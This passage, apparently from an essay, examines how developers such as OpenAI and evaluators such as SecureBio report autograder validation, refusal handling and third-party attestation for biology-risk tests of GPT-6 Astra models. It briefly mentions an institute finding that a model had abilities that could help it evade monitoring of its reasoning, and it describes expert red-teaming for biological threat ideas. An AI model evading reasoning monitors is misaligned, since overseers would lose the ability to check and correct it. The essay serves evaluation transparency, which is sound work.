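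Refusals also cause confusion because OpenAI and SecureBio treat them differently within the same card. OpenAI counts them as correct to estimate the most a model could do, while SecureBio leaves them out. On TroubleshootingBench, GPT-6 Astra scores 48 percent if refusals count as wrong, about 57 percent if they are excluded and 63 percent if they count as correct. OpenAI reports both the 48 and 63 percent figures, which is good practice. It identifies refusals with automated probes but doesn't report how often the probes are wrong. The probes are in effect a second autograder, and they can change the adjusted score as much as the first can.

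SecureBio has also published an example of experts questioning an answer that earned full marks. The answer came from a helpful-only version of GPT-6 Astra, on a test related to the screening of DNA orders, and was the first SecureBio had seen receive full credit on both criteria. Experts then found possible problems with its efficiency and reliability, and left open whether it would work in practice. Details like these help readers interpret a score, which would have given a more alarming picture if reported alone. A single response doesn't show how often full marks and practical success differ.

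Lack of time may explain some of the missing validation. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio got access to the model on October 26, sent preliminary findings on October 30, and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release. Nobody could find experts, train them and have them grade 960 answers in the first four days. But three experts who were already available could each grade 50 answers in a little over four hours, at five minutes per answer. The evaluator could add results from longer protocols to the final report.

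### What developers have reason to withhold

McCaslin and colleagues accept that developers should leave out grading details that could help someone do harm, such as the rubric for a hazardous question or a list of the fatal mistakes an autograder missed. They also allow reports to omit details that could identify individual graders, who are easier to identify in a field with few specialists.

Another reason to keep a grading prompt private is that a developer who knows what an outside grader rewards could train a model to produce it, deliberately or not. This argument is stronger for an evaluator such as SecureBio than for a developer that grades its own models, since that developer already knows the prompt.

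Neither reason covers most of what is missing from the cards. The following invented statement describes the 200 protocols from the earlier example on measuring agreement, and contains no biology at all:

> A model from another company graded each answer once. Three biologists independently graded 200 randomly chosen answers that nobody had used to adjust the rubric or the instructions. The autograder passed 38 of the 40 answers that most of the biologists passed, and 24 of the 160 that most of them failed. Its kappa with each biologist was 0.59, and the biologists' kappa with one another was 0.82.

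A reader could use these four sentences to calculate the autograder's sensitivity and specificity, correct the reported pass rate, and see that the autograder was less reliable than another biologist. If a developer objects that agreement figures for one narrow topic would draw attention to what the model does well there, it could publish a single figure for the whole test.

STREAM allows third-party attestation for details that must stay secret. The developer gives the information to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and includes a statement from that body in the system card. Reed and colleagues counted a criterion as met when a report withheld sensitive information but provided such a statement.

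How useful an attestation is depends on what the outside body did. Reading the developer's description of its autograder confirms only that the description exists, whereas having experts regrade some of the answers tests whether it is true. Suppose a developer reports that biologists would uphold 95 percent of the answers its autograder passes. The outside body draws 30 of those answers at random, has its own experts grade them, and endorses the claim only if they uphold at least 28. It would endorse the claim about 81 percent of the time if the true rate were 95 percent, and about 4 percent of the time if the true rate were 80 percent. At five minutes per answer, each expert would need two and a half hours. The outside body has to choose the answers itself, because a developer could otherwise supply ones it had already checked.

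A useful attestation also specifies what was not tested. In the GPT-6 Astra card, for example, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the model had abilities that could help it evade monitoring of its reasoning, but added that the institute had limited time and had not directly tested whether the model did so. A statement about a biology grader could similarly disclose that the experts had read only answers in English, or only answers from an earlier version of the model.

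OpenAI used a similar arrangement for GPT-6.2 Astra, although it was testing the model and not a grader. According to the passage Turner quotes, two experts in pandemic science tried to get sensitive ideas about biological threats out of a helpful-only version of the model in a secure setting. OpenAI withheld their findings because they could be dangerous and published only their overall verdict, that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". Readers have to take that verdict largely on trust, because the evidence for it is the ideas the model produced. For an autograder, the main evidence is a count of right and wrong marks, which a developer can publish without revealing the answers.
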